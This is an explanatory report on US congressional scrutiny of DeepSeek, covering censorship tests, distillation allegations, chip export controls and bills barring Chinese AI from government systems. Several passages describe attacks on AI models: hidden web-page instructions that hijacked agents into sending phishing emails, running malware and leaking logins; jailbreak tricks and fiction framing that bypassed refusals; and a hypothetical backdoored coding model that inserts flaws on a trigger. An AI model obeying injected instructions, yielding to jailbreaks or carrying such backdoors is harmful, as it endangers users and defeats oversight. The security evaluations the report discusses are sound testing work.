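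In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek was already sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. This accusation is stronger than the committee's, which rested mainly on what Chinese law allows, but outsiders have no way to check it. The official also said that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the military and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify the records.

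Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that American models also take in people's data and that their makers do not explain how they use it. That is a fair complaint about American companies, but it does not address the committee's main worry, that the Chinese government can demand whatever DeepSeek stores in China.

### Answers that suit the party

In January 2025, users could see DeepSeek's app censoring its answers. Fortune (2025) reported that when a user asked about Tiananmen Square, R1 began typing an account of the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and offered to talk about something else. It did the same with questions about the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority that Beijing represses. The committee wrote that automated filtering erases answers "before they even appear," but in these cases users saw the answers before the app deleted them.

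The committee's main figure is that DeepSeek alters or suppresses answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The endnote cites *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, a blog post by Webster, the chief executive of Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI models. To get the figure, Webster collected 1,360 prompts that he thought the Chinese government would want censored, about 20 on each topic. He wrote some and generated more with AI. One asked how to get around local media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei.

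R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Webster noticed that it skipped this step before giving a stock political statement, such as a paragraph saying that Taiwan has always belonged to China. He therefore counted every answer without reasoning as censored, or 1,156 of the 1,360 (85%). He thought most of the remaining prompts were not specific enough to China to trigger a refusal.

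The 85% figure is the refusal rate on questions Webster picked because he expected refusals, so it does not measure how often a typical user runs into censorship. It also does not show how DeepSeek compares with American models, because Webster had not yet given them the same questions. He reached R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many companies' models, so the figure does not measure refusals in the DeepSeek app.

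The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing center in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made a fairer comparison in September 2025 by asking American and Chinese models the same sensitive questions. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

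*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 matched party talking points more often than the American models, though still in a small share of its answers. The rates were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI counted party narratives, while Webster counted refusals on an older model, so his 85% and these rates measure different things. Both support the committee's basic claim that DeepSeek's models favor Beijing. CAISI's results suggest that an American who asks in English gets much less propaganda than the committee's number implies.

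CAISI also found that language mattered when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Its score in Chinese was similar to that of R1-0528, a DeepSeek update that CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

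Webster found the refusals easy to get around. He could often get an answer by asking for it as part of a novel or by setting the question in another country. He guessed that DeepSeek had done the minimum needed to satisfy the censors. However, testers for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the slant. These results are compatible, because it is much easier to get one forbidden answer from a model than to make sure that none of its other answers favor the party.

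### Training on American models' outputs

The committee concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy American models. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees got around safeguards to extract "reasoning outputs," the intermediate steps that its o-series models write before answering and that OpenAI normally hides from customers. These steps are valuable to a competitor because they show how to reach an answer. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek had used its models to grade other models' responses and clean up training data, and that R1's phrasing resembled that of OpenAI's models.

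Similar phrasing is weak evidence, because by 2025 the internet was full of text written by ChatGPT, and any model trained on web pages would pick some of it up. OpenAI's records of who used its accounts and for what could be much stronger evidence, but the public cannot judge them, because the committee quoted one paragraph from OpenAI and cited a document on file. The report gives no endnote for its most dramatic claim, that DeepSeek staff bought dozens of accounts under aliases through a network of international banking channels.

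The committee called the distillation "unlawful," but the only rule it quoted was from OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers from using the company's outputs to build competing models. Breaking a contract is not normally a crime. Using a false identity to get an account might be, but the committee did not identify a law that DeepSeek had broken.

DeepSeek responded in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They said they had trained it mostly by trial and error, rewarding it for correct answers.

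DeepSeek did admit to some indirect copying. In a statement reproduced in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the company said that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1's base model, the general-purpose system that DeepSeek then trained to reason, may have learned from those answers. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of the base model's initial training.

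Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the Nature paper, said he could not completely rule out that R1 had been trained on OpenAI's examples. But other labs had tried DeepSeek's method, and their results suggested that it worked well enough without those examples. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial as convincing as a denial in any publication could be.

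This evidence shows that DeepSeek could have built R1 without copying OpenAI's reasoning, but not that it did so. The denials are also narrower than OpenAI's accusation. They don't address whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to grade responses or filter data, so both companies could be telling the truth about the parts they chose to discuss.

OpenAI renewed its complaint in a February 2026 memo to the Select Committee. The memo accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work and described "new, obfuscated methods" for evading OpenAI's defenses, according to the Taipei Times (2026). An article in Just Security quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and hidden their access behind other companies' routers.

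Later that month Anthropic, another American company, explained in more detail how it had identified DeepSeek. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its model Claude to DeepSeek. The accounts had shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and Anthropic said that request metadata let it trace the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade responses.

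DeepSeek also used its accounts to ask Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to use them to train its own models to steer users away from such subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using an American model to help develop the censorship that the committee complained about.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and probably came from a small team. He pointed out that the best models now learn largely through trial and error on their own attempts, which another company's model cannot supply. Lambert still thought distillation could save a lab a lot of time in an area where it was behind. Nobody knows how much use of their models the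 American companies failed to detect.

Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls, which it already supported. Anthropic's evidence also came a year after R1 and concerned a different company's model, so it does little to settle how DeepSeek trained R1, though it makes the committee's general suspicion more believable. The committee was probably right that DeepSeek had used outputs from American models, but it had much less basis for calling R1 "an imitation AI model." A month before the committee's report, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had warned that attributing DeepSeek's success to theft and propaganda would be a great mistake, because the company had made real breakthroughs of its own.

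### Restricted Nvidia chips

The committee wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly" uses tens of thousands of chips that are "currently" restricted. "Currently" matters because the United States restricted different chips at different times, and buying one before its ban was legal. The committee took its numbers from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that estimated DeepSeek's access to four types of Nvidia chip.

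| Nvidia chip | SemiAnalysis estimate | When the US restricted sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | October 2022 |
| H100 | 10,000 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | April 2025 |

Half of the estimated chips are H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a license until the month the report came out. The committee recommends that the government restrict the H20. Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese customers and sold it legally until 2023. High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 chips before the 2022 controls, which could account for the A100s. The H100s are the hardest to explain as legal purchases, because Nvidia had barely started selling them when the ban took effect.

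The committee's evidence of smuggling came largely from Singapore. It wrote that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports to DeepSeek. According to the Reuters story carried by NDTV, the charges were for fraud, and the link to DeepSeek came from local media. The committee also noted that Singapore accounted for a large share of Nvidia's reported sales, while shipments there brought in less than 2% of the company's revenue. Smuggling could explain some of this gap, but so could companies ordering through Singapore offices for delivery to data centers elsewhere.

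DeepSeek has since reported in the Nature paper that it trained R1 on 512 H800s. It also admitted for the first time to owning A100s, which it had used to prepare experiments with a smaller model, according to CTV News. It put the cost of turning the base model into R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Even if all this is true, DeepSeek could still have smuggled chips for other work.

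The State Department official who spoke to Reuters in June 2025 said DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. The official would not say whether it had succeeded. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s bought after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that the chief executive of another AI company had claimed. Nvidia replied that its review showed DeepSeek using "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100."

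Records that Moolenaar cited in January 2026 fit Nvidia's account of the H800s better than they fit an allegation of smuggling. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that the records showed Nvidia helping DeepSeek get more out of its H800s. Moolenaar treated this as a failure of American policy, and it may have been one. But in a letter quoted by LexisNexis, he conceded that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as a legitimate customer in 2024, when nobody had publicly linked DeepSeek's technology to the Chinese military.

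The accusations about newer chips are more serious. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that dealers were taking servers apart, getting the parts through customs under false pretenses and reassembling them in China for DeepSeek. According to The Decoder, Nvidia said it had no evidence of the "phantom" data centers in that story but would follow up on any reports. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it had no legal way to import. Arab News reported that the official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, and that Nvidia declined to comment.

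The case that DeepSeek has some smuggled chips has grown stronger since the report, although much of it depends on people who will not give their names or their evidence. The public evidence is much weaker for the committee's suggestion that smuggled chips made R1 possible. The committee also criticized Nvidia for designing chips that fell just within the rules, which Nvidia did partly by burning out parts of its best chip. Nvidia replied that it follows the government's directions "to the letter." Since the government chose the limits, Nvidia's designs are a better reason to change the limits than to blame the company.

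### What the government's own tests added

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation covered much more than propaganda. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some of them private so that developers could not have trained on the questions. The center did not investigate where user data went, how DeepSeek had trained its models or which chips it had used, so the results bear on only one of the committee's four accusations, that of censorship.

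They did expose a problem that the committee had barely considered. Companies increasingly use AI models as agents that read email, browse websites and run programs. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, which the agent may follow. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

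R1-0528 also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. For an office that wants an AI agent to handle its email, these results are more worrying than the model's opinions about Taiwan. But they aren't evidence of bad intent, because a company in a hurry could produce the same results by spending little on security.

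Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." A department with a political interest in the result deserves some suspicion, but CAISI has also published results that favor DeepSeek. In 2025 it emphasized that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini. But the following spring, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reported that the new DeepSeek model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

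CAISI's later evaluation also gives a better estimate of the American lead than the committee's anonymous executive did. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, although the model looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish. The eight-month estimate is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of them were not public. CAISI reported no censorship or security tests for V4 Pro, so the alarming figures from 2025 may not apply to DeepSeek's newer models.

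### The app and the downloaded model

The committee used "the app," "the chatbot" and "the model" interchangeably, although DeepSeek's own app and its open weights carry different risks. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* explains that data goes to servers in China unless the user runs the model locally. CAISI, for example, ran V4 Pro on chips in the cloud, where DeepSeek could not see the prompts.

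The accusation about user data mostly doesn't apply when an American company runs the weights on its own machines, because the China Mobile code was on DeepSeek's login page and the privacy policy covers DeepSeek's own service. Anyone who hijacked an agent built on the model could still steal the American company's data.

Some of the censorship remains when people run the model without the app. The filter that deleted answers about Tiananmen in front of the user is part of the app, so it goes away. But what the model learned in training stays in the weights, and Ticong reports that the party's talking points still appeared when people ran the models locally. The owner of the weights can try to train the talking points out, though the Swedish agency found difficulties with this.

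The accusations about distillation and chips concern how DeepSeek made the model, so they apply equally to the weights and the app. But the alleged conduct doesn't harm an American who downloads the model in the way that sending data to Beijing harms the person whose data it is. The two accusations are reasons to make it harder for DeepSeek to build its next model, and banning the app would do little to stop distillation or limit its access to chips.

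### Two parties, two press releases

Both parties endorsed the report, but they described it differently. The Republican release, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), states that the model "was trained using material unlawfully obtained" from American models. The Democratic release, House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), adds the word "likely" to nearly the same sentence. The committee wrote "highly likely" in the report, so the Democrats slightly understated its confidence and the Republicans presented its judgment as fact. Moolenaar also said that "we now know" the tool exploited American models.

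The Republicans also changed the censorship figure. They said in their release that "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses" are manipulated to suppress content about democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights, but the committee had applied the 85% only to questions on sensitive topics. The Democrats left out the figure, along with a paragraph headed "Corporate Complicity," in which the Republicans accused Nvidia's chief executive of ordering a chip designed to exploit loopholes in restrictions from October 2023. The committee's report links this to the October 2022 controls instead.

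Members of both parties made some of the same errors. Both releases misspell Liang Wenfeng's name and describe his company as "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought," the official doctrine of China's leader. The committee had written that Xi Jinping Thought guides the government project behind the technology district where DeepSeek operates, which describes the district's planners rather than DeepSeek. Both releases also say the data goes to the Chinese Communist Party, but the committee's evidence shows only that it goes to China.

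### The recommendations and "strategic surprise"

The committee's first recommendation has ten parts, eight of them about export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, would get more money. Commerce would restrict the H20 and similar chips, and chipmakers would have to build location verification into chips before exporting them to countries with a high risk of smuggling. People who report violations could receive a share of the penalties. The committee also wants controls on remote access to American chips, the loophole that iFlytek had used.

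The other two parts concern the models. A federal agency would develop security standards to help American developers prevent distillation and theft, and the government would stop buying Chinese models or allowing them on its devices. Members later put this second idea into several bills. The committee was alarmed that millions of Americans were using DeepSeek, but it proposed protecting the data only of those who worked for the government.

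The committee sent Nvidia a separate letter asking it to identify its customers in China and certain other Asian countries, and to provide its communications with DeepSeek and any contracts with restricted Chinese entities. The law firm Mintz's summary, *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*, gives the deadline as April 30, two weeks after the report.

The second recommendation is to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise related to advanced AI." A strategic surprise is a move or discovery by an adversary that changes the balance of power before a government has prepared for it. The committee feared that an adversary might weaponize an advanced AI system and gain a decisive advantage before a war began, a much broader concern than the surprise "through the use of the app" that The Washington Times described. R1 was a warning because a Chinese company had built it despite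 American efforts to hold China back.

To avoid being surprised, the committee wanted Commerce and other agencies to track China's progress toward AGI by identifying the most important researchers, data centers, energy projects and smuggling networks. It wanted the national security agencies to include AI in their war games and draw up contingency plans. It also wanted the head of the Pentagon's technology security office to be an appointee confirmed by the Senate, which would give the military more weight in export decisions.

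These proposals are more modest than the USCC's program to reach AGI first, and they address whether China is trying to build AGI at all, a question the commission had largely skipped. An agency that tracked Chinese data centers and researchers might find out whether a secret program existed, which would be useful to know before Congress spent billions on a race.

The committee does not discuss a risk dialogue with Beijing, even to reject it. This is a strange omission from a plan to prevent surprises, since a crisis channel could give some warning of an accident. It would be much less useful against a weapon that China was hiding, which is the danger the committee had in mind. The committee proposes foreign cooperation only on enforcement, such as working with Japan and the Netherlands to keep chipmaking equipment out of China.

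## Barring Chinese AI from government systems

The two leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP had already sponsored a bill to remove DeepSeek from federal agencies when the committee published its DeepSeek report in April 2025. The report made a broader proposal, which CyberScoop described as a ban on agencies buying or using any Chinese model, and this became a bill in June 2025. Congress has passed neither bill. It has banned DeepSeek at the Pentagon and on the intelligence agencies' most sensitive systems, but not at civilian agencies.

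### A bill against one company

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* on February 7, 2025, less than three weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Seventeen other House members from both parties joined him, including John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi. Democrat Jacky Rosen and Republicans Jon Husted and Pete Ricketts sponsored the Senate version.

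The House bill would give the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove "the DeepSeek application" from their technology. The standards would make exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers, but an agency that used an exception would have to document how it was limiting the risk. GZERO Media's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon* compared the proposal to the TikTok ban for government phones and computers that Biden signed in December 2022.

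The bill's wording fits an employee who opens DeepSeek's chatbot on a work laptop, but it fits other situations less well. An agency that runs DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers has not obviously installed "the DeepSeek application." The bill also covers successor products, but only if they come from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder created, or from a company High-Flyer owns. The Lobby News' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* describes High-Flyer as reportedly DeepSeek's only funder, which does not establish that High-Flyer owns DeepSeek.

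Some agencies acted without waiting for Congress. By June 2025 the Commerce Department and the Navy had banned DeepSeek, according to TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned*.

### The No Adversarial AI Act

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the broader bill on June 25, 2025, with Republican Darin LaHood and Democrat Ritchie Torres, according to the official bill record. ExecutiveGov reported that the Senate sponsors were Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. Also on June 25, Moolenaar opened a Select Committee hearing by saying that "we are in a new Cold War," with AI as the central technology, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*.

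The bill replaces the name of one company with a list. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, a panel of officials from several agencies that deals with security risks in what the government buys, would compile it. The sponsors' text of the *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), dated the day before they introduced it, sets three deadlines, all counted from the day the bill becomes law:

- By day 60, the council must draw up a list of AI that "a foreign adversary" produced or developed.
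- By day 90, the head of each executive agency must review the listed AI and consider removing it.
- By day 180, OMB must publish the list on a public website.

Agencies would finish their first review three months before their suppliers had a right to see the list. After that, the council would have to update the list at least every 180 days.

The foreign adversaries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A "foreign adversary entity" is a wider category, which includes:

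- the four countries themselves
- any foreign person or company that is domiciled, headquartered or organized in one of them, or does most of its business there
- any company in which such people or companies together own at least 20%, directly or indirectly
- anyone under the direction or control of any of the above.

The ownership test adds stakes together. If three Chinese funds each owned 7% of an American start-up, their combined 21% would make it a foreign adversary entity, even if none of them had a seat on its board. A company with 19% Chinese ownership would not count as one unless someone in China directed or controlled it. A Chinese lab that moved its headquarters and legal registration to Singapore might not count either, if its owners had also left China.

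These definitions apply only to the part of the bill that tells agencies what to do. The part that creates the list uses the phrase "foreign adversary" without defining it. The definitions say the phrase means one of the four countries, so a strict reader could conclude that the list should contain only AI made by governments, not by companies such as DeepSeek. The sponsors plainly did not intend this, and the council would almost certainly list DeepSeek anyway, but a company could use this reading to challenge its listing.

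The relevant section of the bill has "prohibition" in its heading but only requires agency heads to "review and consider for exclusion and removal" the AI on the list. An agency could consider removing a Chinese model, decide to keep it, and still comply. Press reports nevertheless described the bill as a ban. ThePrint's *US lawmakers propose to introduce ‘No Adversarial AI Act’*, for example, said the bill would bar agencies from using models developed in China.

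To remove the models, the bill refers agencies to an existing power in section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code, which lets an agency head exclude a technology supplier that poses a security risk. The agency normally has to notify the supplier, give it 30 days to respond and find in writing that no less drastic measure would work. The bill would add a common list and require agencies to consult it. This might matter a good deal, since few officials would want to explain to Congress why they had kept a listed model.

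An agency head could also make an exception where the AI was necessary for:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or analysis
- counterterrorism or counterintelligence
- avoiding harm to "mission critical functions."

The agency head would have to notify OMB and two congressional committees in writing of any exemption. The text gives Congress no role in granting exemptions, though TechRadar reported that they would come from Congress.

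To get an AI product off the list, its owner would certify that no foreign adversary had produced or developed it, and supply evidence. If the council agreed, it could remove the product, but it would not have to, and it would have no deadline to respond. The procedure is for correcting mistakes about where a product came from, so a Chinese developer could not get its model removed by proving that it was safe.

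### What has become law

Both bans that Congress has enacted are in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The broader one, section 1532, covers the Pentagon. The statutory text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gave the defense secretary 30 days to require the removal of all AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer. The ban extends to any entity that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it has at least a 20% stake, which closes the gap between funding and ownership that Gottheimer's bill left open. The ban covers "artificial intelligence" rather than an application, so it also applies to downloaded weights run on a Pentagon server.

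Pentagon contractors may not use DeepSeek's AI on Pentagon contracts, but they can still use it for other customers. Congress was stricter with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. Under the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, agencies generally cannot contract with a company that relies on Huawei equipment, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the government's work.

For all other Chinese developers, section 1532 requires the secretary only to "consider" issuing guidance against AI that the secretary determines to be a national security risk. If the secretary issues such guidance, contractors must follow it too.

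Several expert summaries miss this distinction. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes section 1532 as prohibiting AI from all four countries, as does the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, applies the term "Covered AI" to every AI company based in China, but Congress limited it to DeepSeek, High-Flyer and High-Flyer's affiliates.

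These readings could change what contractors do, because Freshfields expects that contractors will have to certify that they comply. A company that knowingly certifies compliance falsely can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. A cautious contractor may therefore drop Alibaba's and Moonshot's models along with DeepSeek's, which would give the law a wider effect than Congress voted for.

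Congress (2025) put the ban for the intelligence agencies in the yearly intelligence authorization, which it passed as part of the same law. Section 6604 gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing the DeepSeek application and its successors from "national security systems," including those that contractors run, with exceptions for national security purposes and research. National security systems include those that handle intelligence or classified information, but not routine ones such as payroll. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* gives the full text.

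The table starts with the measure that applies to the narrowest group of users and ends with the one that covers the widest range of AI. None of the four measures covers Congress, the courts or state governments.

| Measure | AI covered | Who must act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 6604 | DeepSeek application and successors | Intelligence agencies, on national security systems | Law |
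| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1532 | All AI from DeepSeek, High-Flyer and High-Flyer's affiliates | The Pentagon and its contractors | Law |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | DeepSeek application and successors | All executive agencies | In committee |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Listed AI from four countries | All executive agencies, which must consider removal | In committee |

The two standalone bills have hardly moved. In July 2026, PolicySoup's legislation-tracking page *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* still listed Gottheimer's bill in the House Oversight Committee, and the site listed the No Adversarial AI Act there in September. The Senate has its own version of each, and LegiPlex's *Us Congress House Bill HB4142* lists S. 2177 as the companion to the No Adversarial AI Act. All of these bills will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them.

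The DeepSeek bans passed because they were in the annual defense bill, which Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in the legal commentary *The NDAA*, call one of the few "must-pass" bills. They note that the Huawei ban of fiscal 2019 passed the same way. That ban applied to the whole government, so Congress can use a defense bill to pass a ban that extends beyond the Pentagon.

The next NDAA is the obvious place to try again. By October 15, 2026, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In a July survey of the AI provisions in the drafts, Basumallik and colleagues found measures on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities, but mentioned no new ban on Chinese models. The two chambers can still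 add one when they negotiate the final text. A broader ban could also go in the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the Senate Intelligence Committee approved in May.

### Proposals from 2026

In 2026, members of Congress called for wider bans more often than they drafted them. In July, Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urging a ban on Chinese models for both agencies and contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. A CNBC report that month, excerpted on Slashdot, said the administration could consider procurement bans that also covered companies serving the government.

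In November, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report makes 12 recommendations, including that the government bar the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such a ban would go well beyond the No Adversarial AI Act, which does not mention contractors.

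The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a milder bill that would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. A Senate bill from July would prohibit "certain" AI models across the government. Its title, which AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* gives in full, suggests that it targets fabricated exploitation material rather than Chinese AI, and so is not a successor to the No Adversarial AI Act.

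### An American coding tool with a Chinese model inside

Suppose the Department of Agriculture buys a coding assistant from an American company. The company downloaded an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, trained it further on programming tasks and runs it in a data center in Virginia. Slashdot's excerpt describes a similar real product, Composer 2, which the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi.

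No enacted ban applies to the Department of Agriculture, because it is a civilian agency. Gottheimer's bill would not apply either, because Moonshot is unrelated to DeepSeek.

Under the No Adversarial AI Act, the department's lawyers would first check the list. Kimi would probably be on it, but the American company's altered version might not be. The bill has no rule for derivatives, and Moonshot developed most of the altered model while the American company developed the rest.

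A bigger obstacle is that the duty to consider removal applies only to listed AI "provided by" a foreign adversary entity, and an American company is providing this tool. The company is a foreign adversary entity only if Chinese investors own 20% of it or someone in China directs or controls it. Using a model that anyone can download doesn't put the company under the developer's control.

The No Adversarial AI Act probably does not cover the coding tool, because it lacks the wording on components that Congress used in the Huawei ban. That ban covers any system that uses Huawei equipment as a "substantial or essential component," and the bill's sponsors could have copied those words. The department could still argue that Moonshot indirectly provided the model by publishing it. Even if the bill did cover the tool, the department would only have to consider removing it.

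The answer changes if the Pentagon is buying a model that came from DeepSeek. Section 1532 covers AI that DeepSeek developed, no matter who sells it. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. A contractor facing triple damages would be unwise to rely on the argument that Perplexity developed this version, because nearly everything the model can do came from DeepSeek.

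A model's origin is harder to establish than the law implies. In January 2025 DeepSeek also released altered versions of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. It had trained them on answers from R1. Section 1532 bans these versions because DeepSeek developed them, even though Meta did most of the work. But it would not stop the Pentagon from buying a tool built on Kimi unless the secretary had issued the optional guidance.

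All of this assumes that the buyer knows what is inside the tool. In their foreword to the November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee wrote that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. They recommended an "AI bill of materials," a list of the components in an AI product. A ban meant to cover the coding tool would need something like this, because otherwise it would mainly catch vendors that disclose which model they used.

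### A government laboratory that tests Chinese models

A careless ban could stop CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, from testing whether a new Chinese model will help someone write malware or deceive its users. The government would then know less about the models it was worried about.

The No Adversarial AI Act has an exception for evaluation and testing, and much of the center's work would also count as scientific research. But the center could not grant itself the exception. The commerce secretary, as head of the agency, would have to determine that using the model was necessary, then notify OMB and the two committees. The center would need the exception only after the department had decided to exclude the model, so testing could continue until then.

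The bill does not specify whether a single exception could cover a whole testing program. If the department needed a new exception for every model, the paperwork could delay results until a newer version had replaced the model being tested. Congress could prevent this by writing a standing exception for testing centers.

Section 1532 has the same problem for the Pentagon. The secretary may waive the ban for "evaluation, training, testing, or other analysis needed for national security," but only case by case and with steps to limit the risk. A university needs such a waiver to test DeepSeek's models under a Pentagon contract, but not to test them with its own money, because the contractor ban covers only work on the contract.

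Gottheimer's bill requires exceptions for national security and for "security researchers". A study of malware or hijacked agents would easily qualify. A health agency laboratory testing whether DeepSeek's app gives dangerous medical advice would have a weaker claim to an exception, because the bill has no general exception for research.

Experience so far suggests that a ban and a testing program can coexist. Commerce had already banned DeepSeek when its testing center published the September 2025 evaluation of the company's models. Supporters of wider bans also depend on such tests. In the November report, the chairmen cited NIST's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu was the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks. The main risks to safety testing are therefore delay and excessive caution. All four measures make at least some allowance for research.

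### Data, hidden behavior and the use of origin as a test

The sponsors' strongest argument is about data. Chinese law can force DeepSeek to hand over what users type, so the government doesn't need proof that it has done so before telling employees to use another chatbot, especially since they have plenty of alternatives. But this argument doesn't justify removing a model that runs entirely on American servers.

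Supporters rely on the danger of hidden behavior to justify barring downloaded models. Cotton warned in his letter that Chinese models might contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances." A backdoor here is a behavior that the developer trains into a model and that only a particular trigger sets off. For example, a coding model might write sound programs until a prompt mentioned a certain military system, and then insert a flaw. Nobody can find such a trigger by reading billions of weights, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

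Cotton is right about the limits of auditing, but he wrote only that backdoors "may" be there. The security failures that CAISI measured in DeepSeek's models differ from backdoors because anyone could exploit them and ordinary tests find them.

The main objection is that a model's country of origin is a poor measure of its risk. An American model with weak safeguards can leak an agency's files, while a Chinese model on a computer with no internet connection cannot send anything to Beijing. The 20% ownership test has the same weakness, because a passive investor with 21% may have less influence over a model than an engineer who answers to Chinese intelligence.

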